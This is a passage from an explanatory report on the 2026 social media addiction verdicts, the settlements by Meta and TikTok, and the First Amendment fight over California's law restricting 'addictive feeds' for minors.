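The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found, under a stricter standard of proof, that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed another $3 million in punitive damages. KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* gives the totals as $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. These sums are very small for either company, though a thousand such verdicts would total $6 billion.

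### What the jury decided about ranking

None of the 14 questions mentions ranking. The questions on each form are about the whole platform, so some jurors could have blamed notifications and others the recommendations. The forms don't separate Reels or Shorts from the rest of Instagram and YouTube.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that K.G.M. "was harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content", and noted that jurors had been repeatedly told not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This reasoning fits infinite scroll and notifications well but ranking less well, because jurors who ignore content can consider how ranking keeps a user watching but not what it shows her.

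*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both companies appealed in July, Meta first. The broad wording of the forms could matter on appeal. If the appeals court decided that Section 230 covers recommendations but not notifications, it could not tell from the forms whether the jury would have reached the same verdict on notifications alone.

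### The states and the school districts

Meta also lost a trial in New Mexico the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) gives the total as $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The case was largely about child predators, so it is weak evidence about feeds.

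The states' main case against Meta is part of a federal litigation in Oakland, California, that has gathered thousands of claims since 2022. Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims under their consumer protection laws. All 29 also accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. A jury of eight was to advise the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision.

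The trial opened on 18 August, and on 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. The case therefore produced no finding about Meta's ranking.

School districts have had less success in California's state courts. Los Angeles Unified and others are suing for money and changes to the apps (Sanganeria, 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*). But a state appeals court has refused to revive claims by four districts in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, agreeing with a lower court that they can't sue for negligence or nuisance (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Meta's settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts in the federal litigation intact.

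### What the settlements change

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the terms. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Meta must also restrict their use at night, limit their daily time, hide like counts by default and prompt them to take a "productive pause". Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults. The privacy researcher Jennifer King pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll.

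Anyone who doesn't switch keeps the engagement-ranked feed. Many may never find the option to switch, since many YouTube users similarly don't know about "Not interested". Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the settlement relies on parental controls instead of addressing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving".

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, which is more than outside researchers usually get. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. The public might then never learn whether the changes worked.

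TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before the case was due to go to trial. Alabama had sued in 2025 over the app's "addictive properties", mainly its personalised algorithm. According to Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, the settlement's changes resemble Meta's but apply only to teenagers in Alabama. They include the option of a non-personalised feed, a two-hour daily limit, a ban on use from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use.

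Teenagers in TikTok's own test of time-limit prompts averaged less than two hours a day, so a typical one would not have reached the two-hour limit. The limit could still help the heaviest users if it is harder to dismiss than those prompts were. The night ban would affect anyone who scrolls after midnight, however little they watch during the day.

Restricting one app may also just move teenagers to another, as happened with adults who gave up Instagram in the 2020 trial. Meta's settlement partly takes this into account by making about $5 billion of its payments depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Alabama's extra $183.8 million depends on enough other states settling with TikTok.

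### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's 2024 law, SB 976, goes further than the settlements by prohibiting companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. For now, the ban applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, but from 1 January 2027 companies must follow state rules on checking age. Companies must also let parents limit a child's time on such a feed, with one hour a day as the default.

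Under the law, a feed is addictive if it selects users' posts or videos based "in whole or in part" on information that the viewer provided or that is associated with the viewer or their device. There are exceptions for searches and for videos or creators the viewer has expressly requested, and the viewer can ask the app to block or prioritise particular videos.

This definition covers personalisation based on any signal. A feed based on survey answers, like Meta's for Reels, would probably count as addictive, because the answers are information about the viewer. The European Commission, by contrast, wants TikTok to rely more on what people say they want. But California's law seems to let a company rank videos by how long everyone else watched them. In the example of the two invented videos, A could still rank above B for every teenager in the state because it holds the average viewer ten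 seconds longer.

New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024. It requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds and for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The law does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. New York and other states have supported California's law in court.

### Is a ranking formula free speech?

The First Amendment protects the freedom to choose which of other people's words to publish. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from politicians it had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that remove or demote posts under their own content rules. But it left open whether the protection extends to feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

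Meta, TikTok and Google argue that their personalised feeds are protected because they convey a message, roughly that the company thinks the viewer will find these videos interesting. They also point to the human decisions behind the systems, including the decision to maximise engagement. This argument is awkward because K.G.M.'s lawyers are blaming two of the companies for that same decision. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow told the court that the site's recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".

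Judge Edward Davila rejected these arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* of 5 August 2026. He divided the making of a feed into two steps. A company first applies its content rules, which express its views: a ban on hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad. It then uses a value formula to rank the remaining videos for each viewer. Davila found that this ranking expresses no such view. A run of cat videos, for example, doesn't mean that the company's leaders think cats are good. The feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The law does not regulate the companies' content rules.

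Davila's mirror metaphor describes the predictions well but the weights poorly. Whether a viewer sees video A or video B can depend on how many points the company subtracts for a dislike, which she doesn't control. Douyin's formula also includes creators' earnings, which have nothing to do with her interests. Davila's conclusion could still be right, because choosing weights isn't necessarily speech. A company may set them to keep people watching without having any opinion about the videos.

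His reasoning would give more protection to a company that ranked videos by its own opinion of them. Earlier in the dispute, in 2025, the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect "users' revealed preferences". A feed that promoted videos its editors considered thoughtful would be near the first end, and one that ranked by watch time would be near the second. States may therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than editorial ranking.

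The companies also argued that the law violates young people's right to receive information. Davila replied that they can still search for any video. Search is less helpful on a short-video app, where people seldom know in advance what they want to see. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also defends teenagers' own rights. Still, a teenager without a parent's consent could get recommendations not based on her data, so the law restricts personalisation more than access.

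Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he acknowledged that further evidence could show that the feed rules are unconstitutional. In 2024 he had blocked other parts of the law, including default limits on night-time notifications. The companies asked the Ninth Circuit in September to stop California enforcing the feed rules. The state replied on 6 October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).
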